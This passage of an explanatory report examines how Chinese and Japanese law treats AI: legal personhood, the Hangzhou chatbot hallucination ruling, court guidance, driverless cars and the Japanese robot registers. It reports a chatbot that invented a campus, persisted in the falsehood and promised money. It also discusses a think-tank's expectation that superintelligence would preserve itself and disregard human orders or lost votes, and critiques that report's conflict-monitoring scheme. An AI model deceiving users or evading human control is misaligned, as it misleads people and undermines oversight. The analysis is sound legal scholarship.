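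China's list of three kinds of civil subject is closed. An organization becomes a legal person only in the ways that statutes provide, and China's Legislation Law reserves the basic institutions of civil law for the national legislature, so a court that recognized a fourth kind of civil subject would be doing the legislature's job. A court also could not easily fit AI into one of the existing three, since an AI system is neither a human being nor an organization. Unlike Utah, China therefore needs no special law to stop judges from recognizing AI as a civil subject. The same list limits who can be an author, as the Beijing Internet Court explained in a copyright case from its *Typical Cases Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

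Unincorporated organizations, such as partnerships, offer a precedent for giving AI legal status. Chesterman and Sukhanov both worry that companies would use a robot with no money to avoid liability, but a partnership is a civil subject that doesn't protect its investors in this way. The Chinese legislature could create a similar status for AI, with the owner liable for whatever the AI could not pay. The benefit is less clear, since the victim would usually end up suing the owner anyway.

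### The invented campus

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The chatbot made up a campus and presented it as real, an error known as a hallucination. When Liang objected, the chatbot kept saying the campus existed. After he showed it evidence that it was wrong, it said it would pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its information was incorrect, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

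Liang took the suggestion and claimed 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the chatbot. He argued that the false information had misled him and that the chatbot's message was a binding promise of compensation. The company replied that the message did not express its own intention, that it had taken reasonable care, and that Liang had not shown any loss.

The court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a commentary by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the judgment to December 2025. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG gives January 2026, which cannot be right because the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had already taken effect. Neither side had appealed. The court had not published the judgment by February 2026, so lawyers outside the case have had to discuss it without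 the full text.

The court first considered the chatbot's promise to pay. Under Chinese law, such a promise is a "declaration of intent", a statement by which someone means to create or change a legal relationship. Only civil subjects can make one, and the chatbot was not a civil subject, so it could not have bound itself.

But Liang was suing the company, so he needed to show that the company had made the promise through the chatbot. The court held that the chatbot was not the company's agent, representative or messenger. It found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot as a programmed tool to communicate a decision to pay compensation. It also held that Liang could not reasonably have relied on the message, because people generally understand that AI-generated text is uncertain.

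Under this reasoning, companies can still be bound by some promises made through their software. If an airline decides to refund any passenger whose flight is more than three hours late, and sets up a chatbot to tell them so, the airline would probably have to pay, because it made the decision and the chatbot only communicated it. The American rules on electronic agents lead to much the same result. The Hangzhou court did not have to decide the harder case of an AI agent that negotiates prices for a shop, where nobody at the shop chose the particular price.

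Liang would probably have been no better off if the chatbot had been a civil subject, because it would have had no money to pay his claim.

### Fault, not product liability

Liang also claimed compensation for the false information itself. If the chatbot was a "product", the company would be strictly liable for its defects and he would not need to prove fault. The court held that the chatbot was a service, partly because China's interim administrative measures on generative AI classify it as one. The court added that a chatbot's output has no standardized, stable quality that anyone could inspect. Ordinary fault liability therefore applied under Article 1165 of the Civil Code, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault.

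The court also argued on policy grounds that AI-generated content does not usually create a high risk, that developers have limited control over a chatbot's answers, and that strict liability could hold back innovation. Sukhanov, by contrast, treats limited control as a reason for strict liability. The Russian rule on sources of increased danger makes sense for vehicles, and the Hangzhou court seems to have been right not to put a chatbot's mistake about a campus in the same category. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, however, applies strict liability to software.

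The court then divided the company's duty of reasonable care into three parts. Providers have a strict duty to review for illegal or harmful content. They must take effective measures to improve accuracy but need not guarantee it, since nobody could check every answer to every question users might ask. They must also warn users clearly about the chatbot's limits and use the technical safeguards that are standard in the industry. The court found the company not at fault. CTILS reports that the company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, had completed the required security filings, and had shown the court several layers of technical safeguards.

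The court also found no harm, because the invented campus had not affected any of Liang's later decisions. The claim would therefore have failed even if the company had been careless.

The case is therefore a weak guide to how a court would rule if a chatbot's mistake seriously injured someone. The court did say that providers must meet higher technical standards in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship. The lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons think it is unsettled what further precautions a court would demand if a hallucination contributed to a user's death, especially if the user was a child or mentally vulnerable. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that courts should consider how the content might affect users' rights when deciding how much care a provider owed.

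### How much the ruling counts for

The ruling is a precedent only in a loose sense, although Sixth Tone described it as establishing one. Chinese courts do not have to follow one another's decisions the way a lower court in England or the United States has to follow a higher one. The judgment binds Liang and the company, but another court could later treat a chatbot as a product. Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that Chinese courts have sometimes reached different outcomes in AI cases.

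However, a court could not make AI a civil subject simply by disagreeing with the Hangzhou court, because that part of the ruling rests on the Civil Code. Other courts could more easily depart from the parts on products, warnings and reasonable reliance.

To make decisions more uniform, the Supreme People's Court selects some judgments as "guiding cases", which lower courts are supposed to take into account in similar disputes, and puts others in a national database for reference. Local courts also promote their own decisions. In another AI dispute, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled against a company that had told a worker AI could replace him, then fired him after he refused a demotion and pay cut. *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the court called its judgment an "exemplary case" that could guide later rulings. Such a label may persuade other judges,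 but they remain free to disagree.

### The Supreme People's Court's opinion

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published its 24-article *Opinion on Lawfully Adjudicating Disputes Involving Artificial Intelligence*. The opinion gives judges general guidance and does not decide a particular case. Zhao explains that it is a policy document that ranks below legislation and the court's formal judicial interpretations. It has a lot of practical authority but creates no new law, so it could not have added AI to the list of civil subjects.

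The court's summary of the 24 articles mentions no provision on whether AI is a civil subject, but the wording of the main liability rules implies that it is not. Judges must consider the harm that AI might do to the rights of "civil subjects", then divide responsibility among developers, providers and users. Under Article 3, they must also consider how autonomous a system was, but only to determine whether one of these parties was at fault. A user might therefore be excused because they could not have foreseen what a more autonomous system would do, but the system itself would not become liable.

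Article 3 also makes fault the general rule for harm involving AI, as the Hangzhou court did, unless a statute imposes strict liability or presumes fault. Under Article 7, if a chatbot damages someone's reputation or invades their privacy, the victim can notify the provider, with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. The provider is liable for the harm if it does not then promptly stop the content. A user who deliberately prompts a system to produce such content is also liable.

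The court adapted this rule from the one for websites that host other people's posts. According to Yicai Global's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026), Si Yanli, a deputy director of the court's research office, defended the choice by saying that providers cannot predict what users will type or review every answer. The analogy is imperfect because a provider trained the model that writes the false statement, whereas a website does not write the libel it hosts. A person whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal may also learn of it only after an employer has read it.

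The court's senior judges seem to have seen part of this problem. Jiang (2026) describes the drafting of the opinion in *Technology Is Not an "Exemption Card"*, published in the court's own newspaper. According to Jiang, the committee that approved the opinion insisted that companies could not take the profits without the responsibility, and said that courts might hold a provider liable even without a notice if the infringement was obvious. Jiang also mentions a case in which a court held a provider liable after an AI hallucination fabricated a criminal charge. The Hangzhou ruling therefore does not give chatbot companies general immunity.

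People also cannot escape liability for copyright infringement by pointing out that an AI generated the copy. *Supreme People's Court Issues First Judicial Rules on AI* (Liu Yan, 2026) reports that Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, said responsibility should match each party's control over the system and duty of care. The court ruled out this excuse without mentioning personhood, while Ohio's legislators wanted to rule out much the same excuse with a bill against AI personhood.

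### Faces, voices and the dead

Under Article 4 of the opinion, using AI to make a recognizable digital likeness of someone, and then using or publishing it, infringes their rights unless they consented or a statute allows it. The same applies to training a system on someone's voice to produce a recognizable imitation. If a person uses the likeness or voice to misbehave or make false statements, and this damages someone's reputation, the victim can also sue for that. Article 8 lets victims ask for an injunction, so a woman whose face somebody has put into a fake sexual video could ask a court to order both the user and the AI provider to stop it before it spreads further.

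The opinion also covers what Chinese media call AI "resurrection", in which a company or a relative creates a digital version of someone who has died. If someone makes or uses such a figure without authorization and damages the dead person's name, likeness or reputation, close relatives can sue under Article 994 of the Civil Code. According to Jiang, the drafters added this at the committee's request.

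The digital figure has no rights, even if it talks exactly like the dead person it imitates. The dead person is not a civil subject either, since legal personality ends at death, but the law still protects their name and reputation and lets relatives enforce that protection. If AI systems one day deserve some protection for their own sake, a legislature could likewise protect their interests and appoint humans to defend them in court, without making the systems civil subjects. It would still have to be convinced that AI systems have interests, whereas nobody doubts that the person who died had them.

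### Who drives a driverless car?

The opinion treats physical machines differently from chatbots. Sun (2026), a vice president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *Translating the Rules* that AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, come under product liability because they can injure people directly. To decide whether one is defective, judges consider its purpose, its ability to learn by itself, and how far the user could control it. Chatbots mainly produce information, so liability for them usually depends on fault.

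After a crash, courts first apply the ordinary rules on traffic accidents. The injured person can then claim from the manufacturer or seller if a defect in the car caused the crash. The opinion covers cars that only assist a human driver in more detail, and these are far more common. Liu Xi (2026), in *First Supreme Court Rules on AI Disputes*, describes a familiar problem in which the assistance system switches itself off a second before the collision, leaving the human formally in control at impact. Under the opinion, if a defect and the driver's carelessness together caused the harm, the victim can claim from both the driver and the manufacturer or seller. Courts can also order companies to hand over the car's records, which victims could hardly get themselves.

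However, the driver and the manufacturer each pay only their own share. *Understanding the Supreme People's Court's New Rules* (An, 2026) reports the drafters' view that suing the manufacturer helps when the driver cannot pay and the insurance is too small. It helps only partly, because if the driver is responsible for 70 percent of the harm and has no money, the manufacturer still owes only 30 percent. Sukhanov objected to the Russian draft of March 2026 for the same reason.

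Fang (2026), in *Using the Courts to Fasten AI's "Seat Belt"*, describes this as human and machine sharing responsibility. The phrase is misleading if taken literally, because the manufacturer or seller pays the machine's share.

Criminal law can also treat a person as the driver when nobody is in the driver's seat. In September 2025 a drunk man surnamed Wang turned on his car's driver assistance system, fitted a device that defeated its safety monitoring, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car drove for 20 minutes before it stopped. A court sentenced Wang to a month and a half of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan, and the Supreme People's Court made this guiding case 271. The case establishes that an assistance system cannot replace the human as the driver.

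Fully driverless cars make that rule harder to apply, since there may be no human driver to blame. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law went to the national legislature's standing committee for a first reading in August 2026. Liu Xi reports that it would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for traffic violations that occur while the self-driving function is on. The ordinary rules would apply when the function is off. Zhang Li, dean of law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told An that passengers might also have some duty to supervise the car, but that too few driverless cars were on the road yet to tell.

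### Software that seems human

Chinese regulators have also addressed the possibility that users will mistake software for a person. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published for comment draft interim measures on human-like interactive AI services, such as companion chatbots. The draft covered services that imitate human personality and ways of communicating and that engage users emotionally. The measures took effect in July 2026.

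Under the draft, providers would have to tell users prominently that they were dealing with an AI, not a human, and remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Staff would have to take over the conversation if a user talked about suicide. The draft would also have forbidden services that imitate the relatives of elderly users.

A notice of this kind can prevent factual mistakes, such as believing that a human is typing the replies. It probably does less about attachment, since someone who knows that a companion is software may still grieve when the company shuts it down. The break reminders and the rule on elderly users address attachment more directly. These rules would protect the user but would not settle whether a companion chatbot could have interests of its own.

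### The planned AI law

China had no general AI law when the Supreme People's Court issued its opinion, and the court gave this as a reason for relying on existing statutes. In May 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, said it was working on "comprehensive legislation" for AI, according to Zhang. *China's AI Legislation* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, reports that China has committed to further research on an AI law and then to drafting one.

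DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) is an English translation of an unofficial draft, not the government's bill. Scholars in a project of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote the draft.

The legislature could use an AI law to add a fourth civil subject, since the limits on courts do not apply to it. The State Council's 2017 development plan, to which Fang traces Chinese AI policy, called for the law to clarify the "legal subjects" of AI and their rights, duties and responsibilities. This could mean that AI systems might themselves become subjects, or that the law should say which people and companies are responsible for them. The rules that courts and regulators have produced since then fit the second reading much better. For example, An (2026), in *Supreme People's Court Clarifies Rules for AI Intellectual Property Disputes*,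 reports that under the court's opinion, a human who used AI is recognized as the inventor if that person made a creative contribution.

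## What legal status do Chinese scholars propose for AI?

Quite a few Chinese scholars have urged the legislature to add AI to the Civil Code's list of civil subjects, which courts cannot do. Much of this debate took place while the legislature was still preparing the Code. Wang Liming (2018), in *New Challenges to Civil Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asked the drafters to leave room for emerging technologies. The finished Code has no category for AI.

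Scholars hold three main positions. Some think AI is a tool and can only be a legal object. Others would give it limited legal personality, with certain rights and duties, but keep humans responsible for much of the harm it causes. A third group wants a new kind of legal subject, the "electronic person", alongside human beings and companies. Part of the disagreement is about timing. In *Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots* (2018), Sun Zhanli treats today's AI as a tool but expects that strong AI, with intelligence like a human's, might one day have legal personality through a legal fiction.

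### AI as a tool

Wu Handong argued in 2017 that a robot has no sufficient claim to be a legal subject, because it is not a living human being and it differs from a company, which has a will of its own and consists of human beings. Feng Jie reports this argument in *Jurisprudential Reflections on the Legal Status of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and defends the same conclusion much more fully.

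Feng Jie thinks a legal subject has to meet two conditions. It must be able to understand rights and duties and act on them, and there must be a good reason to give it rights and duties in law. Slaves met the first condition, but legislators refused to make them legal subjects. Companies meet the first condition because the law attributes the decisions of the people who run them to the company. They meet the second because limited liability and separate assets are useful to people.

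Feng Jie argues that robots fail the first condition because they know facts but not norms. A chimpanzee beaten for taking another's banana learns that taking bananas leads to beatings, but not that taking the banana was wrong. Feng Jie says the same of robots, including those that work out their own rules from data. A program can find earlier cases that resemble a new one and report what the judges decided, but it cannot understand why courts ought to treat like cases alike.

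This argument was easier to accept in 2019 than it is now. Language models can explain the difference between being able to take something and being entitled to it, and they often apply it correctly to new examples. Feng Jie could answer that they only imitate people who understand the difference, but would then need a way to tell imitation from understanding. Newborn babies are also a problem for the argument, because they are legal subjects but don't understand any norms. A guardian can act for a baby, and a statute could presumably appoint somebody to act for a robot. Feng Jie replies that a robot acts by itself, so the law has to attribute its actions to humans, whereas it attributes human actions to a company.

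Feng Jie's argument about compensation is stronger because it doesn't depend on what machines understand. A robot starts with no property, so there are three ways to pay its victims. Its owner, manufacturer or user could pay directly. They could set up a compensation fund, which would itself be a legal person. Or the law could make them buy insurance, as it does for cars. None of these methods requires the robot to be a legal subject. Feng Jie holds that the people behind a robot must answer for it unless the robot can itself profit from its work. But whether a robot can keep its profits depends on the law, so people who want to let robots own property could use this exception to support their case.

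Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2020), in *The Challenge of AI Damage to Traditional Tort Law and Legislative Response*, propose rules that keep AI a legal object. They classify it as a product and would make its designers strictly liable, alongside those already covered by product liability. The designers, rather than the victims, would bear the burden of proof on whether the design was defective. This is far more favorable to victims than the Hangzhou court's later ruling on the invented campus.

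### Limited personality

Some scholars describe AI as neither a thing nor a person. Feng Jie rejects this, arguing that anything able to hold even one right is already a legal subject. On this view, an AI with limited personality would be a legal subject with fewer rights, rather than something between a subject and an object.

Yuan Zeng proposed limited legal personality for AI in 2017 and defended it again in *Revisiting the Legal Personality of AI from the Functional Perspective* (Yuan Zeng, 2020). The criterion is whether granting personality is useful, so an AI could be a legal subject without having a mind. Legal personality has expanded over the centuries because legislators needed to solve practical problems, and Yuan Zeng thinks AI now raises several, including who pays for harm and who owns what an AI produces.

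Yuan Zeng's main rule on liability is to "pierce the AI veil". The phrase comes from company law, where courts occasionally "pierce the corporate veil" by ignoring a company's separate personality and making its shareholders pay, mainly when the shareholders have abused the company. Yuan Zeng would make this the default for AI, so that a company couldn't avoid liability by shifting it to a robot with no money. But if victims normally claim from the humans behind the AI, its legal personality does little to settle who pays. Personality would have to be useful for something else, such as owning property or making contracts.

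Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (2018), in *On the Fictional Legal Personality of Artificial Intelligence*, would borrow more from company law. They propose a state register of AI systems and independent personality for registered systems, on the principle that human rights come first. A register would at least make it clear which system was the legal person, which is hard to determine when software runs in many copies.

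Shi Guanbin of Hainan University proposes two sources of money for compensating victims. In *On the Civil Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence*, Shi (2019) compares compulsory insurance to a company's registered capital, the sum its founders commit to it. The insurance payout would serve as the AI's own assets. In an earlier article, *Copyright Protection for Works Created by Intelligent Robots*, Shi (2018) also proposes using the robot's earnings. The owner would hold these on the robot's behalf, and victims could claim them once the insurance had run out.

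Suppose a delivery robot that is insured for 1 million yuan and has earned 200,000 causes 1.5 million yuan of harm. Under Shi's scheme, the victim would receive 1.2 million and could try to recover the rest under product liability if the robot was defective. The owner would lose the robot's earnings but apparently none of their own money. Shi sees no legal or ethical obstacle to such a scheme, but does not think it is urgent, since existing law can still deal with the problems. In Shi's view, whether to give AI legal personality depends on whether doing so would serve human interests better.

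Some scholars would give each self-driving car an "instrumental personality" and a fund provided by its manufacturer, developer and driver. They often compare the car to a company. Feng Jue questions this comparison in *The Property Basis for Allocating Liability for Accidents Caused by Self-Driving Cars* (2020), arguing that a company collects scattered money into one large sum that it can use, while giving each car its own fund scatters the money again and leaves it idle until there is a crash.

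Separate funds also lose the main advantage of insurance. If 10 cars in a fleet of 10,000 each cause a million yuan of harm in a year, an insurer can cover all of it by collecting about 1,000 yuan per car, plus its own costs. If each victim could claim only from the fund of the car that hit them, each of the 10,000 funds would need to hold a million yuan.

Feng Jue also considers the comparison with the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could trade with because the slave was a rational human being. A self-driving taxi that earned fares and paid for its own electricity could also, in a sense, take part in trade. But Feng Jue thinks it would be much cheaper for one company to manage all the taxis than for each to have separate accounts.

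These are good objections to a separate fund for every car, but they apply less well to Shi's scheme, in which an insurer would pool the risk. As Feng Jie argues, though, insurance can pay the victim whether the car is a person or a thing. Defenders of limited personality therefore need to show that it has a benefit insurance cannot provide.

Some have proposed replacing liability with a common compensation fund, modeled on the American fund for vaccine injuries. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for each disease it protects against, pays for that fund. Feng Jue thinks the comparison fails because vaccine injuries are rare and spread fairly evenly over time, whereas a software failure or cyberattack could disable all the self-driving cars in an area at once. Such a fund for self-driving cars would usually hold too much money and occasionally far too little. Insurers face the same problem, although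 Feng Jue does not apply the argument to them. Feng Jue also worries that manufacturers who were no longer liable would have less reason to make their cars safer, and would keep them liable to the full extent of their assets.

### The electronic person

In *On the "Electronic Person" as a Legal Subject*, Guo Shaofei (2018) argues that electronic persons should be full legal subjects. Guo defines an electronic person as an autonomous machine or system, built with electronic technology, that has features of human intelligence. Unlike the Russian Grishin draft, the definition includes software without a body. It excludes cash machines and automated share trading because they only follow preset steps.

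Guo judges autonomy and reason by behaviour. For Guo, a self-driving car that waits at red lights, adjusts its speed and avoids pedestrians shows judgement much as a human driver does, and whether it is aware of doing so matters less. Judging by behaviour avoids Feng Jie's difficulty in telling imitation from understanding, but it is a low standard. A robot vacuum cleaner also perceives its surroundings and decides where to go, so Guo would need to say how much judgement is enough.

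Guo illustrates the practical benefit with a care robot that detects its patient is short of household supplies and orders some. The goods are high quality, but the patient thinks they cost too much. If the robot is a thing, the patient must bear the full consequences of the purchase and may stop trusting the machine. If it is an electronic person, it can act as the patient's agent under the ordinary rules of agency. However, those rules would still make the patient pay if the robot had stayed within its authority. If it had exceeded its authority, the shop might have a claim against the robot, but could collect only if the robot had money.

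For injuries, Guo proposes two layers of legal subjects. The electronic person would be liable, and a human or company behind it would bear that liability indirectly and to a limited extent. Guo thinks the limit would encourage people to develop AI, but victims would go partly uncompensated unless insurance or the robot's own property made up the difference. Yuan Zeng's rule of looking first to whoever is behind the AI protects victims better.

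Guo cites several foreign precedents, including the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on electronic persons, Saudi Arabia's announcement that year that it had made the robot Sophia a citizen, and a 2016 letter in which American regulators said Google's driving software could count as a "driver" under federal law. These precedents are weaker than Guo suggests. The European resolution never became law, and the American regulators were interpreting a word in vehicle safety rules, which gave the software no property or duties. Guo also relies on the State Council's 2017 plan, but the plan's mention of AI's "legal subjects" is ambiguous.

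A full legal subject might also face criminal punishment. Feng Jie reports, but rejects, Liu Xianquan's view that strong AI could recognize and control its own actions and do harm outside the limits of its programming. Ye Liangfang, in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Qualified Subject of Criminal Responsibility?*, answers that AI is capable only in single fields, has no consciousness or free will, and cannot feel the pleasure of crime or the pain of punishment. General-purpose models have since made the point about single fields outdated. The point about pain still matters if punishment is meant to make offenders suffer. If the aim is only to change their behaviour, developers can retrain or switch off a system without a trial.

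In *The Victim's Perspective*, Jia Jian (2021) asks on what basis criminal law could protect AI entities from people. This brings the debate closer to the idea that machines might have a moral claim to rights. But protection need not involve legal personhood. As Feng Jie points out, criminal law already protects property from people who destroy it, and the property has no rights. Owners may normally destroy their own things, so the harder question is whether an AI could have interests that its owner must respect.

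### Marx, Kelsen and human interests

Part of the Chinese debate depends heavily on Marxism. Yuan Wei, in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, starts from historical materialism, Marx's theory that the way a society organizes production shapes the rest of its life. Yuan Wei holds that AI differs fundamentally from human beings and that its benefits and dangers come from how people use it, which ultimately depends on the mode of production. This fits the view of AI as a tool and directs attention to who owns it.

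But Guo uses Marx to support recognizing AI as an electronic person. Guo reads Marx as saying that a subject is free, has its own purposes, and is responsible for what it does. Guo finds that AI already has some freedom, but that its purposes are weak and its responsibility is unclear, and expects technology and new laws to supply what is missing. Marxism therefore does not settle the dispute, because Yuan Wei and Guo would first have to agree on whether a machine could become the kind of subject Marx described.

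Most of the legal arguments could be made in any civil-law country, and they don't depend on a view of socialism. Feng Jie relies mainly on the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who treated a legal person as a convenient name for a bundle of rights and duties. Feng Jue draws on German and French theories of property and on American research into how companies separate their assets from their owners'. Shi's comparison with registered capital and Yuan Zeng's with the corporate veil would also make sense to a Brazilian or German lawyer.

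Scholars on all sides start from the premise that law should serve human beings, which is also official policy. The government's 2026 measures on AI ethics reviews list promoting human welfare and keeping AI controllable among their principles. Feng Jie uses this premise to argue that AI should be a legal object, while Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei use it to argue that AI should have legal personality, partly so that it serves people better and does not become a "superhuman" subject. The premise rules out arguing that an AI should have rights for its own sake even if humans gain nothing. The official emphasis on control would also be hard to reconcile with an electronic person that could lawfully disobey its owner.

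### Has generative AI changed the debate?

Generative AI has given supporters of legal personality a new factual argument. *Rethinking on Establishing the Legal Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that the understanding these systems show and the growing size of their models justify independent legal status. It would class AI agents as persons of limited capacity, a category that in China includes children aged eight and over, and give them guardians. Under the Civil Code, a guardian pays for harm that a ward causes if the ward's own property is not enough. Victims could therefore claim from the guardian, whereas under Guo's scheme they might have nobody to claim from.

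Guardianship rules exist to protect human beings, which is a drawback when they are applied to AI, as Rybin noticed in the Russian debate. A guardian in China must act in the ward's best interests. If an AI's guardian had the same duty, a company that switched off an old model to save money might be breaching it. The legislature could remove that duty, but the guardian would then effectively be an owner.

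Other recent supporters have refined the theory more than the practical rules. *Bounded Rational Existence* (2024) would give different levels of rights to robots that can reason about what would have happened had they acted differently. *Further Exploration of Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence Legal Fiction* (2024) would make AI a legal subject within a "human-centred order", with supervisors, property and rules for ending its existence.

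Some scholars still view AI as an object. *The Response of Japanese Law to the Demands of the New Era of Informatization* (2025) recommends that China leave the Civil Code largely unchanged and deal with AI through special laws and liability insurance. AI systems have changed more since 2018 than the legal proposals, most of which still adapt the rules for companies, children or dangerous products.

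### Fudan's contract with superintelligence

A think-tank report for the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 departs further from the earlier debate. The report, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of Superintelligence*, is not government policy. Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026), mostly philosophers at Fudan University in Shanghai, expect AI that far exceeds human abilities to have experiences of its own, know how to preserve itself and act autonomously. They reject the view that such a system would be a mere tool.

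The report describes AI's status inconsistently. Its summary calls AI a "new subject" that is starting to reshape the economy, and a later chapter calls superintelligence a new agent and an "other". But the same chapter states that AI is not a subject in the legal or ethical sense, even though people may come to trust it and depend on it emotionally. These statements are compatible if "new subject" refers to AI's role in society rather than its rights. The report proposes an ethical contract between humans and machines, but no amendment to the Civil Code.

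Under the contract, an AI system would monitor itself for moral conflicts. In the report's example, a robot must break down a door to save someone inside but also has a rule against damaging property. Ordinary logic can't handle an act that is both required and forbidden, so the system would mark the conflict with a special value, "Both", and stop. It would then describe the problem to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public. The committee's decision would be final and become a new rule for the system.

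This would keep humans in charge, but the method for detecting conflicts is doubtful. The system would compare how well it and a reference model predict each piece of incoming text, and raise an alarm when the accumulated difference exceeded a threshold. That measures how unusual a situation is for the system, not how morally difficult it is. The system might miss a familiar kind of fraud but raise an alarm over a harmless message in a rare dialect. The person behind the door also may not be able to wait for a committee.

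A later chapter seems to give up the committee's final say. It imagines a society in which humans and superintelligent systems can all propose changes to the contract, and a human who has refused any technological enhancement has the same voting weight as a superintelligence. An "ethicist AI" would arbitrate disputes and call everyone, including the superintelligence, together to renegotiate. The superintelligence would have more political power than Guo's electronic person, which might own property but would not necessarily vote on the rules. Giving each system one vote also requires a rule for whether ten thousand copies of one system get one vote or ten thousand.

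Yang Qingfeng and colleagues defend equal votes on practical grounds. They argue that a superintelligence would have no reason to obey human orders, because it would be far stronger than humans. But a superintelligence that could safely ignore an order could also ignore a vote it had lost, unless it valued the contract for some other reason. Salib and Goldstein's argument for giving AI systems property avoids this problem, because a court could take the property away, but only while humans are strong enough to enforce the court's decision.

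## How have Japan and South Korea dealt with the legal status of robots and AI?

Japanese officials have encouraged the country's reputation for welcoming robots into society. They issued a family register for a robot seal in 2010 and a residence certificate for a chatbot in 2017. Neither document seems to have granted any rights. When a government study group later worked out who should pay for harm involving AI, it considered only people and companies.

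In South Korea, a 2017 bill raised the idea of electronic personality for robots, but the idea did not become law. In October 2026, a Korean law professor reopened the question by asking what legal personality for AI could do for humans.

### A seal with a family register

Paro is a therapy robot modelled on a baby harp seal. *UAA's Cyber-Ethics Conference brings robots home* (McCoy, 2016) reports that the Japanese government granted it a *koseki*, or family register, in 2010, naming its creator, Shibata, as its father and 7 November 2010 as its birth date. McCoy was reporting on a talk in Alaska by the anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, who argued that Paro was entitled to a *koseki* because it had a Japanese father, and that robots therefore had "an avenue to citizenship". *Looking Ahead by Going Back*, an essay published by the Society for East Asian Anthropology, also treats a *koseki*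 as proof of citizenship.

A real *koseki* (family register) has serious legal effects. Jones (2019) explains in *The Robot Koseki* that each one covers a married couple or a single parent, and any children who share their surname. Municipal staff keep the registers under the Ministry of Justice. Only Japanese nationals can have one, so a foreign spouse appears just as a note in the Japanese partner's register. Some family relationships do not exist in law until someone registers them. For example, 12 newlywed couples killed in a 1966 plane crash had not registered their marriages, so they were not legally married, which reportedly complicated the compensation talks with the airline.

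Paro's register is very unlikely to have been a legal *koseki*, and was most likely an honour with no legal effect. As Jones describes the system, a *koseki* can record only the family relationships in the Civil Code, and staff reject filings that do not fit. Building a robot does not make someone its parent. Registration also does not make anything a legal person. Jones cites an estimate that about 3,000 children born in Japan each year go unregistered, and they are still persons, though they face great practical difficulties.

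Robertson's example works better as a criticism of how Japan treats foreigners. McCoy reports that the talk contrasted Paro with a man who could not claim Japanese citizenship despite his marriage, and that many in the audience found it unsettling for a machine to have more rights than a human. Paro probably has no rights, but the *koseki* has a long history of excluding people. Jones writes that when Japan formally gave up its colonies in 1952, everyone in the Korean and Taiwanese registers lost Japanese nationality, including ethnic Japanese who had married into Korean or Taiwanese families. Their descendants might understandably resent a robot having even a ceremonial register.

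The SEAA essay, drawing on Robertson's work, connects Japan's enthusiasm for household robots to former prime minister Shinzo Abe's vision of the family, in which women would be more willing to marry, have children and live with elderly relatives if robots helped at home. Robertson disputes the idea that Japan is inherently "robot-loving", as Gray (2026) notes, but people in Japanese robotics often cite Shinto, Buddhism and friendly cartoon robots to explain their own attitudes.

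### A seven-year-old chatbot

In November 2017, the Tokyo ward of Shibuya gave a "special residence certificate" to Shibuya Mirai, a chatbot on the messaging app LINE that plays a seven-year-old boy. Ward officials wanted to make local government more familiar to residents and hear more of their opinions, according to *AI 'boy' granted residency in central Tokyo* (2017). The newspaper Dawn described the certificate as a place on a "real-life local registry". The World Economic Forum's *This AI has officially been granted residence* (2017) compared Mirai to Sophia, Saudi Arabia's robot citizen.

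Japan's ordinary resident register is separate from the *koseki* and has had its own statute since 1967. It certifies where people live, and municipalities use it to compile electoral rolls and collect resident tax, as an interior ministry working group explains. These purposes hardly apply to Mirai, a chatbot with no home or income whose persona is a seven-year-old boy, too young to vote. The certificate was probably publicity, which would fit with the ward's decision to release a statement about the boy's hobbies through Microsoft. A ward cannot amend the Civil Code, so the certificate would not have helped Mirai inherit money left to it in a will.

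The ethics code of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) requires AI to follow the same principles as JSAI's own members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society". In Carnegie Council's *Designing the Workplace with AI and Robots, with Arisa Ema*, Arisa Ema attributes this clause to researchers' wish to create AI that resembles human beings. She wants people to think harder about what AI's membership in society would mean, since many humans still do not have enough rights. The code is not law, and the clause sets a condition for membership without giving AI any rights.

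Fumio Shinpo, a professor at Keio University, took a firmer position in 2015, proposing eight principles for robot law. As Jones summarizes them, robots must obey human orders, must not govern individuals and may not "become people".

### A register of responsible humans

Jones, who teaches law in Kyoto, thinks the *koseki*, Japan's family register, would be a useful model for regulating robots, while stressing that it has been a harsh way to regulate families. Robots that met certain technical and legal standards would go on a register, and lawmakers could give registered robots legal advantages. For example, the people behind a registered robot might be liable only for negligence, while those behind an unregistered one would be strictly liable. The law might also protect recordings that a registered companion robot makes in its owner's home. Jones offers these rules as illustrations and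 leaves open whether they would be good ones.

The *koseki* appeals to Jones because it shows outsiders who belongs to a family and who can act for whom. A robot is also the product of a group, including its manufacturer, programmer, owner and user, and anyone it injures needs to know which of them to approach. Jones suggests treating robots as "perpetual children", with the register identifying their "parents".

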